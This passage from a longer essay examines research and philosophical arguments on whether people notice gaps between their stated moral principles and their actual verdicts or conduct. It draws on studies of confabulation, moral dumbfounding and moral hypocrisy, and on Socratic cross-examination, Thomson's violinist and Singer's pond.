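*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

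Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, they fall back on shared ideas about why people choose things, such as the idea that shoppers pick stockings for their quality. An outsider could give the same explanation, and it is correct only if the shared idea happens to be correct in that case. A sincere explanation of one's own choice that doesn't give its actual cause is called *confabulation*. In experiments on "choice blindness", people even give reasons for choices they never made.

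In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had made their claim almost impossible to refute, because they counted wrong explanations as evidence for it and attributed accurate ones to ideas that happened to be right. They also pointed out that the experimenters learned of an influence by comparing groups of people, while each participant, like the recruiter in her normal work, saw only one version. Smith and Miller thought psychologists should ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do.

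The stocking example is also less clearly a case of error than it seems. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right, finds each as good as the one before, and settles on the last. Position affected her choice only by determining which pair she looked at last. If she says she chose that pair because it seemed as good as any, she is describing her thinking correctly, unless she adds that she would have chosen it wherever it was in the row.

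### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, with reasoning added afterwards. Part of his evidence, described in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), came from interviews he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000). The interviewers told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students condemned them and gave reasons such as the risk of genetic defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out these harms, many students dropped their reasons but still condemned the pair, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*.

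Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged that interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people didn't believe the claim that no harm would follow. Someone who thinks such a relationship is likely to damage a family has a reason to condemn it, even if an interviewer rejects that reason. Others thought breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. Once Royzman and his colleagues excluded people with either belief, hardly any dumbfounded participants remained.

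But people can agree with a reason a researcher offers without having based their judgment on it. In *Reasons or Rationalizations*, Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) excluded people only if they had also given the reason in their own words or applied it consistently to other cases. With this stricter test, they again found evidence of dumbfounding. Royzman's criteria can credit people with reasons they hadn't considered when they made their judgment, while McHugh's can miss reasons that people had but expressed poorly.

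Cushman and colleagues raise a different objection to Haidt's method. People who are asked why incest is wrong are being asked to justify a principle, and they may know that they follow the principle "incest is wrong" without being able to justify it. Many people who can explain that they condemned something more because it was an act rather than an omission would also be dumbfounded if asked why acts are worse. Dumbfounding therefore need not involve an unnoticed gap, since the students may have followed the same principles they professed and had no further justification for them.

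### Do general commitments predict verdicts?

Lombrozo started with people's general principles and tested whether these predicted their verdicts. Participants chose whether lying, stealing, murder, torture, assassination and forced sterilisation were each never permissible, permissible if they produced more good than bad, or obligatory in that case. The last two answers are *consequentialist*, because they judge an act by its results, while the first is *deontological*, because it judges the act by a rule. Most people gave a mixture of the two kinds.

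Lombrozo averaged each person's answers into a consequentialism score and compared it with their ratings of the two train stories. A correlation of 1 would mean that higher scores always went with proportionately higher ratings, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Among people who read only one story, the correlation was 0.22 for turning the train and 0.17 for shoving the man. Among people who read both before judging either, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.25. Even at 0.36, people's stated commitments accounted for only about 13% of the variation in ratings.

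The average of people's answers to all six questions predicted their ratings better than their answers to the murder question alone, even though that question is the most relevant to the stories. If people had been applying a rule about killing, their answers to the murder question should have matched their ratings most closely. Part of the difference may be because a single question is a less reliable measure than six.

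When participants read both stories together, the more consequentialist ones rated the two acts more similarly than they did when they saw the stories separately, while the more deontological ones didn't. Lombrozo takes this as evidence that people's moral commitments influence their judgments, at least when they compare cases. The influence was limited, since 62% of the more consequentialist group still rated the two acts differently, even though both kill one person to save five.

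### Reporting the weights in everyday choices

People do far better when they report how they choose a home. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table listed nine features of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices, much as in policy capturing. The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third, where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

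About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which made their reports easy to get right. With these people excluded, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features, for example whether they had treated all the features they cared about as equally important. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

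Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that an outsider could report a person's weights as accurately as that person could. They showed each new participant all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they reported that person's weights. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. This advantage could still come from something other than introspection. Memories of past choices are a less likely explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate.

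The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiments on homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

But a high correlation doesn't rule out an unnoticed gap. Suppose the true weights a renter gives to the nine features are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. She reports eight of them exactly, but says that traffic doesn't matter to her when its weight is really 0.3. The correlation between her reported weights and the true ones is still 0.95. A person can know nearly everything about how she chooses and still miss one factor entirely, which may be the one somebody else most needs to know about.

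Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's answers to questionnaires about their own self-insight didn't predict their accuracy. Someone's confidence that they know their own reasons is therefore poor evidence that they do.

### When do people succeed?

The experiments on homes made self-knowledge easier in several ways. Each feature had a name and its own row in a table, so participants didn't have to discover what they might be responding to. The researchers had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They saw each feature vary over 100 choices, while the shoppers saw only one arrangement of stockings.

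The form of the question probably helped too, because participants rated a list of features, while those who judged the train stories had to find the relevant difference and put it into words. More people might have recognised the distinction between Ned and Oscar if they had seen it on a list. Hauser and colleagues anticipate this suggestion and reply that people might pick a plausible principle from a list without having used it. A list also doesn't guarantee that people will recognise what influenced them, since the shoppers denied that position had affected their choices even when the experimenters suggested it.

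Principles also seem easier to state when they rely on familiar concepts. People have everyday words for doing something, letting it happen and touching somebody, but many will have met the idea of harming someone as a means only in philosophy, if at all. This fits the finding that people who had read some philosophy succeeded more often, though people who are good at explaining their judgments may also be more likely to read philosophy.

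Finally, people more easily admit to a factor they approve of. People don't mind saying they chose a home for its kitchen. Physical contact is just as easy to notice, but many participants wouldn't accept it as a reason for their verdicts. Morris and colleagues expect similar trouble with choices about other people, where people may prefer not to know their own biases, or may know them and not want to say so.

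Because the studies differ in several of these ways at once, they can't show which matters most. The recruiter who favours elite universities would be a useful test. Her position is much like that of someone choosing a home, in that the university has a name, appears on every file and has varied across 800 applicants. But she thinks the university shouldn't count, and she has never had to compare two applicants who differed only in their university.

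## Do people notice when their conduct departs from their principles?

Someone who says, in response to a thought experiment, that it is wrong to shove a man off a footbridge will never have to make that choice. Studies of conduct compare what people say with what they do when something is at stake, and they often find large differences. Few include evidence about whether people noticed the differences.

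The sociologist Richard LaPiere published the classic example in 1934. He had toured the United States with a Chinese couple at a time when many Americans were openly prejudiced against Asians. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 who replied, 118 (92%) said no.

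Of the 251 places, 118 said they would refuse Chinese guests, but only one had done so. The more welcoming places may not have bothered to reply, but this gap would remain even if every place that didn't reply would have said yes.

A more serious flaw is that LaPiere didn't know who answered his letters. If a desk clerk welcomed the couple and the owner later wrote that the hotel didn't take Chinese guests, the two may have disagreed. Even if the same person did both, the situations were very different, because refusing an unknown group by letter avoids the unpleasant scene of turning away a polite couple at the desk.

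Dockery and Bedeian (1989) point out in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and that his complaint was that questionnaires don't measure it. He wasn't trying to show that people betray their attitudes. On this view, the owners' attitudes matched their conduct, and their letters were a poor guide to both. Nobody asked the owners whether they remembered the couple, so we can't tell from the study whether any of them noticed a conflict.

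### Why one act is a poor test of a general attitude

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed research on whether attitudes predict behaviour. They described attitudes and acts by the same four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. Attitudes strongly predicted behaviour only if the attitude and the act had at least the same action and target. In his letter, LaPiere named the right action, accepting someone as a guest, but the target was a whole ethnic group rather than the two people at the desk.

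Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) studied women's use of the contraceptive pill over two years and found that more specific attitudes correlated more strongly with behaviour. Women's attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill. The correlation rose to 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it in the next two years. A woman who approves of birth control may, without hypocrisy, not use the pill because she prefers another method or wants a baby.

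*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* explains that general attitudes predict a pattern of acts better than they predict a single act. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman (1976) measured people's concern for the environment and later gave them 14 chances to act on it, for example by signing petitions or recycling. The average correlation between concern and a single act was 0.29, but the correlation with an index of all 14 was 0.62. Each act also has other causes, such as a busy week or a dislike of petitions, and these partly cancel out when researchers add the acts together.

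A weak link between a general attitude and one act is not evidence of a gap between principles and behaviour. Saying that you care about the environment doesn't commit you to recycling every bottle. But if a teacher says she never accepts late work, accepting one late essay makes her statement false.

### Supporting equality but not the policies

Political scientists have found that many white Americans support racial equality in principle but not the policies meant to achieve it, a gap they call the *principle-policy puzzle*. In *Are Smart People Less Racist?*, Wodtke analysed white Americans' answers to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2010. He found that 88.8% said black and white students should attend the same schools, but only 23.2% supported busing children between districts to integrate schools. He also found that 71.4% acknowledged that black people face discrimination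 at work, but only 11.8% supported racial preferences in hiring.

These figures don't all describe the same people, because the survey included the question about schools only in its early years, but the difference is still much too large to dismiss. However, wanting an outcome doesn't commit anyone to every method of pursuing it. A parent may sincerely want integrated schools and still oppose busing because she doubts that it works, expects white families to move away, or objects to the government choosing her child's school.

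Wodtke looked for indirect evidence about these explanations. White people who scored higher on a vocabulary test were more likely to support integration in principle, but less likely to support busing. They were also more likely to support environmental laws that restrict people's choices, which suggests that their opposition to busing did not come from valuing individual freedom. The negative link between vocabulary and support for busing was stronger among parents of school-age children, who had more to lose. Wodtke takes this as a sign of self-interest rather than doubt about whether busing works.

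His evidence is suggestive at best, as he partly acknowledges. The survey didn't ask people whether they thought the policies worked, and parents may have thought harder about that question because busing affected them. The tests also compare people with high and low vocabulary scores, so they don't explain why most people in both groups opposed busing.

A more direct test is to keep the policy the same and change who benefits. In *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race Conscious Programs*, Feldman and Huddy (2005) asked white people about programmes for either black or white students. They also measured "racial resentment", which researchers often use as an indirect sign of prejudice. More resentful liberals were less supportive of programmes for black students, but resentment didn't predict liberals' views of programmes for white students. Among conservatives, resentment was associated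 with opposition to race-conscious programmes whichever group benefited. So some conservatives seem to have opposed the type of programme, as they would say they did, while some liberals responded to the students' race.

Federico and Sidanius, in *Racism, Ideology, and Affirmative Action Revisited*, also found that white adults' "principled objections" to affirmative action did not come only from race-neutral values. Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024), in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes*, found that Americans of various races and political views support diversity in principle more than they support policies to promote it.

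Someone who favours integrated schools and opposes busing knows she holds both opinions and can usually say why. She has an unnoticed gap only if the reason she gives isn't why she opposes busing. For example, she might say busing doesn't work, but would happily back an equally ineffective scheme for children of her own race. Survey averages can't show whether any particular person is like this.

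### Professionals who misdescribe their own practice

Chris Argyris, a business theorist, and the philosopher Donald Schön studied how professionals deal with clients and colleagues. In *Theory in Practice* (1974), they called the way people say they would act their *espoused theory*, and the theory that governs what they do their *theory-in-use*. The terms are close to "professed principle" and "operative principle", although saying that a theory governs someone's behaviour is a stronger claim than saying that a rule fits it. Argyris and Schön allowed that people may or may not be aware of a difference between their espoused theory and their theory-in-use.

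Argyris, Robert Putnam and Diana McLain Smith described one such difference in *Action Science* (1985). A management consultant said that if he disagreed with a client, he would first work out what they disagreed about and then negotiate over what evidence could settle it. In a tape recording of a real disagreement, he pushed his own view and dismissed the client's. The recording shows that he misdescribed his practice, but not that he was unaware of this, since he might have left the meeting knowing he had handled it badly.

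An exercise that Argyris used in seminars gives better evidence. He showed professionals part of a conversation in which a manager, Y, told an employee that his work wasn't good enough. They criticised Y for being blunt and judgmental and for not asking for the employee's side. When Argyris then asked them to advise Y, many told him bluntly that he had been insensitive, without giving examples or asking for his side. They had condemned the same behaviour in Y minutes earlier. They had little reason to contradict themselves deliberately in front of colleagues, and they tended to see the problem in each other's advice before they saw it in their own.

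Argyris thought that good manners help keep people unaware of gaps between their principles and their conduct. According to his theory, most professionals try to win arguments, control the conversation and avoid upsetting anyone, so they and the people around them keep their criticisms to themselves. The consultant's clients may complain about him to each other, but if none of them tells him, he can go on believing that he settles disagreements by looking at the evidence.

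This research relies heavily on Argyris's own interpretation of what people said. Almost any criticism can sound judgmental, and he found nearly the same theory-in-use in almost everyone he studied. The pattern may be very common, or his description of it may be loose enough to fit most difficult conversations.

### Principles that shift with the victim

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) used a more controlled method. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter in deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. Of these students, 87% said race shouldn't matter, and 87% said the same of nationality.

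Uhlmann and colleagues then gave 88 other students one of two versions of the footbridge dilemma. In one, a man throws Tyrone Payton in front of a trolley to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he throws Chip Ellsworth III in front of it to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest that Payton was black and Ellsworth was white. Participants judged the act and rated their agreement with general statements, for example that we should never violate core principles like not killing the innocent, even if the result is better. The researchers combined these answers into one index of consequentialism.

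Liberals scored higher on the index when the victim was Chip than when he was Tyrone (p = 0.002). More conservative participants showed no reliable difference. The race of the people saved changed along with the victim's, which is one weakness of the design. In a second experiment, 176 people therefore read about throwing an injured man out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and only his name changed. Again, liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip (p = 0.02), and more conservative people showed no reliable difference.

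The researchers asked some of these participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92% said no. As a group, the liberals seem to have been wrong about this. But each had read only one version, so some of those who said no may have been right about themselves.

To see what happens when people can compare the cases, Uhlmann and colleagues gave both versions of the footbridge story to 38 students, one after the other. The table gives the average scores on the index, where zero is the average for the whole sample:

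| Participants | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| liberals who read about Tyrone first | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| liberals who read about Chip first | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| conservatives who read about Tyrone first | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| conservatives who read about Chip first | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Participants scored the two stories almost identically. The correlation between their two scores was 0.98, and 63% gave exactly the same score twice. All of them said that race should not affect such decisions. But the liberals' scores for both stories depended on which victim they read about first. A liberal who reads about Tyrone first, rejects sacrificing him, and then rejects sacrificing Chip will see two consistent answers. If Tyrone's race influenced the first answer, it influenced the second too, so comparing the answers won't reveal that influence.

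The evidence for that influence is weaker here than in the earlier experiments. The researchers report a significant effect of order (p = 0.032), but their calculation appears to count each student's two answers as independent, although they were nearly identical. Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic and raise p to about 0.13. The evidence that students' two answers were consistent is much stronger, but one possible explanation is that students noticed race was pushing them towards different answers and repeated their first answer to avoid looking biased.

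Conservatives showed a similar bias in an experiment that asked 144 students about the Iraq war. They were more willing to accept unintended civilian deaths in an American attack that killed Iraqis than in an Iraqi attack that killed Americans (p = 0.01), while liberals showed no reliable difference. But the two cases aren't properly matched, because the attackers changed along with the victims, and someone who supports one side in a war may openly think its attacks are better justified.

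In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism. Those who read the patriotic words were then more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths. Uhlmann and colleagues considered this result especially convincing, but it was only just significant (p = 0.05), and other researchers have since failed to reproduce many effects of this kind.

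### Batson's coin

In an experiment published in 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied choices with small but real consequences. Each of 20 participants decided in private how to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant, who would believe that the assignment was random. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The instructions said that most people thought a coin flip was the fairest way to decide, and the researchers provided a coin.

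Ten participants flipped the coin and ten didn't. In each group, nine gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would give at least nine out of ten people the better task only about 1% of the time, so some of those who flipped it almost certainly ignored the result or found a way round it. Even so, those who flipped the coin rated their way of deciding as more moral than the others rated theirs. Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, the desire to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires.

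The ratings don't show that the cheats deceived themselves. About five of the ten should have won the toss by chance, and their honest ratings of the decision as fair could have raised the average. Nobody watched the coins land, so the researchers couldn't separate the winners' ratings from those of people who lost and took the better task anyway.

People who lost the coin flip must have seen how the coin landed, but they could still have misled themselves about what the result meant by choosing their side afterwards. Batson and his colleagues tested this in experiments published in 1999 by labelling the sides of the coin. Far more than half of those who flipped it still took the better task. The researchers then put some participants in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare their behaviour with their standards. About half of those who flipped the coin there took the better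 task.

According to Batson, people without a mirror avoid comparing what they do with what they think is right. If so, they know how the coin landed and that they should obey it, but they don't connect the two. But the mirror might also have made people feel watched, in which case those without one may have known they were cheating. The groups were small, and people's choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

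### Ethics professors

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares the views and conduct of moral philosophers, who might seem unusually likely to notice a conflict between the two, with those of other professors. The survey covered 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects, and asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails. Ethicists expressed stricter views on some matters, but they didn't behave unequivocally better than the other groups on any.

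Eating meat is the clearest example. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. The ethicists' stricter views had little visible effect on what they ate as a group.

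These percentages alone don't prove that any ethicist was inconsistent, because the 37% who ate meat could all have been among the 40% who saw nothing wrong with it. No doubt some did eat meat that they thought they shouldn't, but that looks more like weakness of will than an unnoticed gap, because they reported the opinion and the meal in the same questionnaire and could hardly have missed the conflict.

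Schwitzgebel later suggested, in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), that most people try to be about as good as their peers rather than good by their own standards. An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong, but sees her colleagues eating it, may feel little need to change. Even if she sincerely says that she tries to do what is right, the principle she acts on may be closer to "do no worse than my colleagues". She could be unaware of this even though she knows that she still eats meat.

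The emails provide better evidence that people were mistaken about their own conduct. Most of the professors said they answered nearly all emails from students. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them messages that appeared to come from undergraduates, and the professors answered only about six in ten. Spam filters may have caught some messages, others may have looked suspicious, and some professors may have been thinking only of their own students when they filled in the questionnaire. But some professors probably overestimated how often they reply. This is an easy mistake to make, because professors may remember the replies they wrote but have little reason to remember messages they never opened.

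## How does questioning with analogous cases expose a gap?

LaPiere never asked the hotel owners about the couple they had welcomed, but Socrates would have. In the dialogues that the philosopher Plato wrote in the fourth century BC, his teacher Socrates asks people to state a principle and then to judge a case that it seems to cover.

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, a rich old man named Cephalus says that money is useful mainly because it helps a good man avoid cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates turns this into a principle, that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then imagines that a friend lends you weapons, goes mad and demands them back. Cephalus agrees that it would be wrong to return them, even though the principle requires it.

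Cephalus hardly has an unnoticed gap. Socrates worded the principle, and Cephalus gives his verdict on the weapons at once, as the teacher did about the pupil in hospital. Polemarchus has more trouble with his claim that justice gives each person what is due, which he takes to mean helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates points out that people misjudge each other, so by following this rule they would sometimes help the bad and harm the good. Polemarchus changes it to helping friends who really are good and harming enemies who really are bad. By the end he agrees that a just man harms nobody.

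Partway through, Polemarchus says "I no longer know what I did mean". A clever questioner can confuse people whose beliefs are consistent, so this doesn't necessarily show that his principle and his verdicts differ. Some of Socrates' arguments are poor. In one, he reasons that anyone good at guarding money must also be good at stealing it, so the just man is a kind of thief.

### Laches on courage

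In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates asks Laches, an Athenian general, what courage is, and Laches says that a brave man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates mentions the Scythians, who fight as they retreat. Laches replies that they are cavalry, and that infantry stand fast. Socrates then cites the Spartan infantry at the battle of Plataea, who fell back from the Persians before turning and winning. Laches concedes. He had defended his rule by distinguishing cavalry from infantry, and Socrates had found a counterexample to which that distinction didn't apply.

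Laches next suggests that courage is endurance of the soul. He also thinks that courage is noble and that foolish endurance is harmful, so he accepts that only wise endurance is courage. Socrates then asks him who is braver, a soldier who holds out because he knows that his position is stronger and that help is coming, or an opponent who stands up to him from the weaker side. He also asks him to compare an expert at diving into wells with someone who dives in without the skill. Laches says that the soldier on the weaker side and the unskilled diver are braver. But he agrees that they are also more foolish, so he has been calling foolish endurance courage. Socrates remarks that people might judge him and Laches brave from what they do, but not from what they say.

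Laches says that courage depends on wisdom, but his verdicts suggest something like "the greater the danger, the braver the man". He doesn't see the conflict until Socrates puts the two together. Even so, Laches conceded more than he had to by letting Socrates treat lack of skill as folly. Diving into a well without training is unskilled, but it needn't be foolish if a child is drowning at the bottom.

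### What does a contradiction prove?

Scholars call Socrates' method the *elenchus*, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Gregory Vlastos gave the most influential modern account of it in 1983. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the debate that followed, sets out his account in five steps:

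1. The answerer states a thesis, p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets him to agree to some further premises, such as q and r.
3. Socrates argues from these premises, not for them.
4. He shows that they entail that p is false, and the answerer agrees.
5. Socrates claims to have proved that p is false.

On Vlastos's reading, the answerer has to believe both the thesis and the premises. Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, also stresses how often Socrates insists on this. When the teacher Protagoras offers to grant a point just because Socrates wants it, Socrates angrily refuses, saying that he wants to test the two of them and not an "if". He likewise accepts Laches's verdict on the unskilled diver only "provided one thinks so", and Laches says that he does. If Laches had been agreeing out of politeness, Socrates would have learned nothing from the contradiction about what Laches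 believed.

Even with sincere answers, the last step doesn't follow from the others. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". In Plato's *Charmides*, a young man says that sound-mindedness is restraint (p). He also agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing (q) and that restraint sometimes isn't (r). These three claims can't all be true, but any two can, so the contradiction doesn't show which one is false. Charmides could keep his definition by giving up q or r. Potter's *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* describes a passage in which Socrates recognises that Protagoras could give up either of two claims, and then rejects the one that Protagoras had proposed.

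Vlastos's solution was that Socrates made two assumptions. The first was that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its falsehood. The second was that his own moral beliefs were consistent, since years of argument had not exposed a conflict among them. If both are right, then all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true, because a false one would conflict with true ones that he also held. He could therefore trust any premise that he himself believed.

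Richard Kraut replied that every argument starts from premises that nobody has argued for, so Socrates needed only premises that were plausible. He also thought it would have been arrogant of Socrates to expect to find a new argument whichever premise the answerer gave up. Vlastos then conceded that the first assumption appears in only one of the early dialogues, the *Gorgias*. According to *The Strangeness of Socrates* in the London Review of Books, for his questions to lead people to the truth, Socrates must still assume that they start from fairly reasonable beliefs, answer honestly, and change their minds for the better.

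Hugh Benson has argued that Socrates' immediate aim was to show that people's beliefs conflict, and hence that they lack the knowledge they claim. A questioner looking for an unnoticed gap also wants to find a conflict, and doesn't need to know what courage really is to do so. But a version of Vlastos's problem remains. The contradiction doesn't show whether Laches usually relies on his definition or on the sense of danger that seems to lie behind his verdicts. If he gives one up, that may only show which was easier to abandon in front of others. The questioner needs more cases to find out which one predicts his judgments.

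### A procedure, and an editor who fails it

*Cross-examination* here means questioning an agent to compare its principle with its own verdicts on analogous cases. An *analogous case* shares the features the principle names, so it should receive the same verdict.

Suppose the editor of a scientific journal says she rejects papers without public data. Her deputy suspects that she makes exceptions for famous laboratories.

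He starts by finding out exactly what her rule covers. He asks whether it applies to studies of confidential medical records, and she says those are exempt. He asks if anything else is, and she says no. "Would it matter who the authors were?" he asks. "Of course not," she says. She has now stated the rule in her own words and listed her exceptions before she needs one.

Next the deputy collects her verdicts on particular papers before she can see what he means to compare. If she judged two similar papers side by side, she might make her answers match, as the students in Uhlmann and colleagues' study may have done with the two footbridge stories. He therefore looks at decisions she has already made, and finds that in March she accepted a paper from a famous laboratory that had not released its data.

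He then needs an analogous case that differs in the factor he suspects, so he includes a similar paper among the submissions he gives her that week. It also lacks public data, but it comes from an unknown laboratory. She rejects it and cites her rule.

The deputy now confronts her with both decisions and asks what the difference was. "Their data are audited," she says of the famous laboratory. "An outside firm checks everything." This is a reasonable answer, since journals want public data so that other people can check the results, and an audit is also a check. But she gave it only after seeing the conflict, so he can't yet tell whether it guided her decision in March or she has just thought of it.

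So he tests the difference on a new pair of papers. She agrees that an audit would be good enough for any laboratory. A few weeks later she receives a paper from another unknown laboratory, with no public data and a report from the same auditors. She rejects it because, she says, "We can't check their data."

The table shows what three different rules would have her do with papers that have no public data and no confidential records:

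| The paper | "Reject them all" | "Accept if audited" | "Accept if the laboratory is famous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| famous laboratory, audited | reject | accept | accept |
| unknown laboratory, audited | reject | accept | reject |
| famous laboratory, not audited | reject | reject | accept |
| unknown laboratory, not audited | reject | reject | reject |

Her decision in March was inconsistent with the rule she states, but consistent with both of the other two. Her latest rejection counts against "accept if audited". She might still require both fame and an audit, so the deputy should also give her a paper from a famous laboratory that nobody has audited. If she accepts it, the audit probably didn't affect her decision in March. If she rejects it, audits matter to her, but only when the laboratory is famous, and she will have to explain why.

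One paper of each kind is not conclusive evidence. The unknown laboratory's paper may have been worse, which the deputy could rule out with a matched pair, two copies of the same paper with different laboratories' names on them. Kagan's objection also applies, because an audit might properly count for one kind of experiment and not for another. The editor may also offer more differences, such as the famous laboratory's long record of reliable work, and each gives the deputy a new prediction to test. If these predictions all fail when the laboratory is unknown, he can predict her decisions better from the laboratory's fame than from the reasons she gives.

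### Four replies, and when each is honest

When the deputy confronts her, the editor can revise her principle, revise one of her verdicts, name a relevant difference between the papers, or deny that the papers are analogous. Any of these can be the right response, as long as she accepts its consequences.

If she says that the journal should accept either public data or an independent audit, she is revising the principle. That is a sensible rule, and she may have meant it all along. Her revision is honest if she would print it in the instructions to authors and apply it to laboratories she has never heard of. A rule that fits only the paper that embarrassed her, or that she forgets when the next audited paper arrives, is suspect.

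To revise her verdict, she has to say that she made a mistake in March. This is easy to say about a paper the journal has already published, so the deputy should look at what she does next. She could ask the famous laboratory to release its data, or send back its next paper until it does. She can also admit the mistake without knowing why she made it. If she doesn't know that the laboratory's name impressed her, the next famous name will probably impress her too.

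If she names a relevant difference, she can keep both her rule and her verdicts by adding an exception. The difference must be real and bear on the rule's purpose, and the exception, like the teacher's, must apply to everyone it covers. When Laches replied that cavalry were a special case, he believed it, and he stopped relying on the distinction after he heard about the Spartans. But a difference can justify a decision without having caused it. If the editor learned of the audit only in June, it can't have been her reason for accepting the paper in March.

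Denying the analogy means saying that the rule never applied to one of the cases. If the famous laboratory had sent a mathematical proof, there would have been no data to publish, so the deputy's example would have been a bad one and the editor would need no exception. Her reply is honest if she can say which papers the rule covers without first looking at who wrote them, and the deputy can check it against what she told him about the rule's scope at the start. If she says only that every paper is different, she is evading the question. Every paper is different, but someone who ignores comparisons for that reason has no rule to state.

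Cephalus found a fifth reply, which was to leave.

### Thomson's violinist

Philosophers use the same method on their readers. Many opponents of abortion argue that a fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that abortion is therefore wrong. In *A Defense of Abortion*, Thomson (1971) accepts for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person. She then asks the reader to imagine waking up attached to a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, only you have the right blood type, and his admirers have kidnapped you and plugged him into your kidneys. He will die if you unplug yourself now, but he will recover if you stay attached for nine months.

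Thomson expects readers to judge that they may unplug themselves. But the violinist is a person with a right to life. Anyone who agrees with her therefore doesn't think that a right to life always includes the use of somebody else's body, so the argument against abortion needs another premise. According to Boonin (1997), Thomson's thesis is that the wrongness of abortion doesn't follow from the two claims that every fetus is a person and that every person has a right to life. This could be true even if abortion is wrong for some other reason.

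TheCollector's *Judith Jarvis Thomson* sets out the common objection that the violinist's admirers kidnapped you, so the case resembles only pregnancy from rape. In other pregnancies, the woman did something she knew might lead to pregnancy. This difference is relevant, but anyone who relies on it can no longer argue that the right to life settles the matter on its own, unless they also hold that people conceived in rape have less of a right to life than others.

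Thomson tests the difference too. Suppose you open a window to air a stuffy room, knowing there are burglars about, and one climbs in. She thinks it would be absurd to say that he may now stay because you are partly responsible for his being there, and more absurd still if you had fitted bars and he got in through a defective one. A critic may answer that a burglar is guilty and a fetus isn't, so Thomson replaces him with an innocent person who blunders in. Critics can still reply that an innocent person can usually leave a house alive. To remove that difference, we would have to imagine a visitor who will die unless he stays for nine months, and verdicts on that case are much less certain.

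Vlastos's problem also applies here. A reader who is surer of the right to life than that you may unplug yourself from the violinist can consistently conclude that you must stay connected to him.

### Singer's pond

Like Thomson, Peter Singer wants readers to keep their verdict about a case, but he wants them to change what they do with their money rather than a principle. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argues that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. In his example, you could save a child drowning in a shallow pond, but wading in would ruin your clothes.

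Singer gives his students the case of a child drowning in a pond when his course turns to global poverty. They say that you should save the child. He asks whether ruining your shoes or being late for work would change that, and they say no. They have now committed themselves to the view that a pair of shoes isn't worth a child's life, so he can ask why they buy shoes with money that could save a child in another country. Since they already know that the topic is poverty, a quick student will see this question coming and might be more guarded in her answers about the pond.

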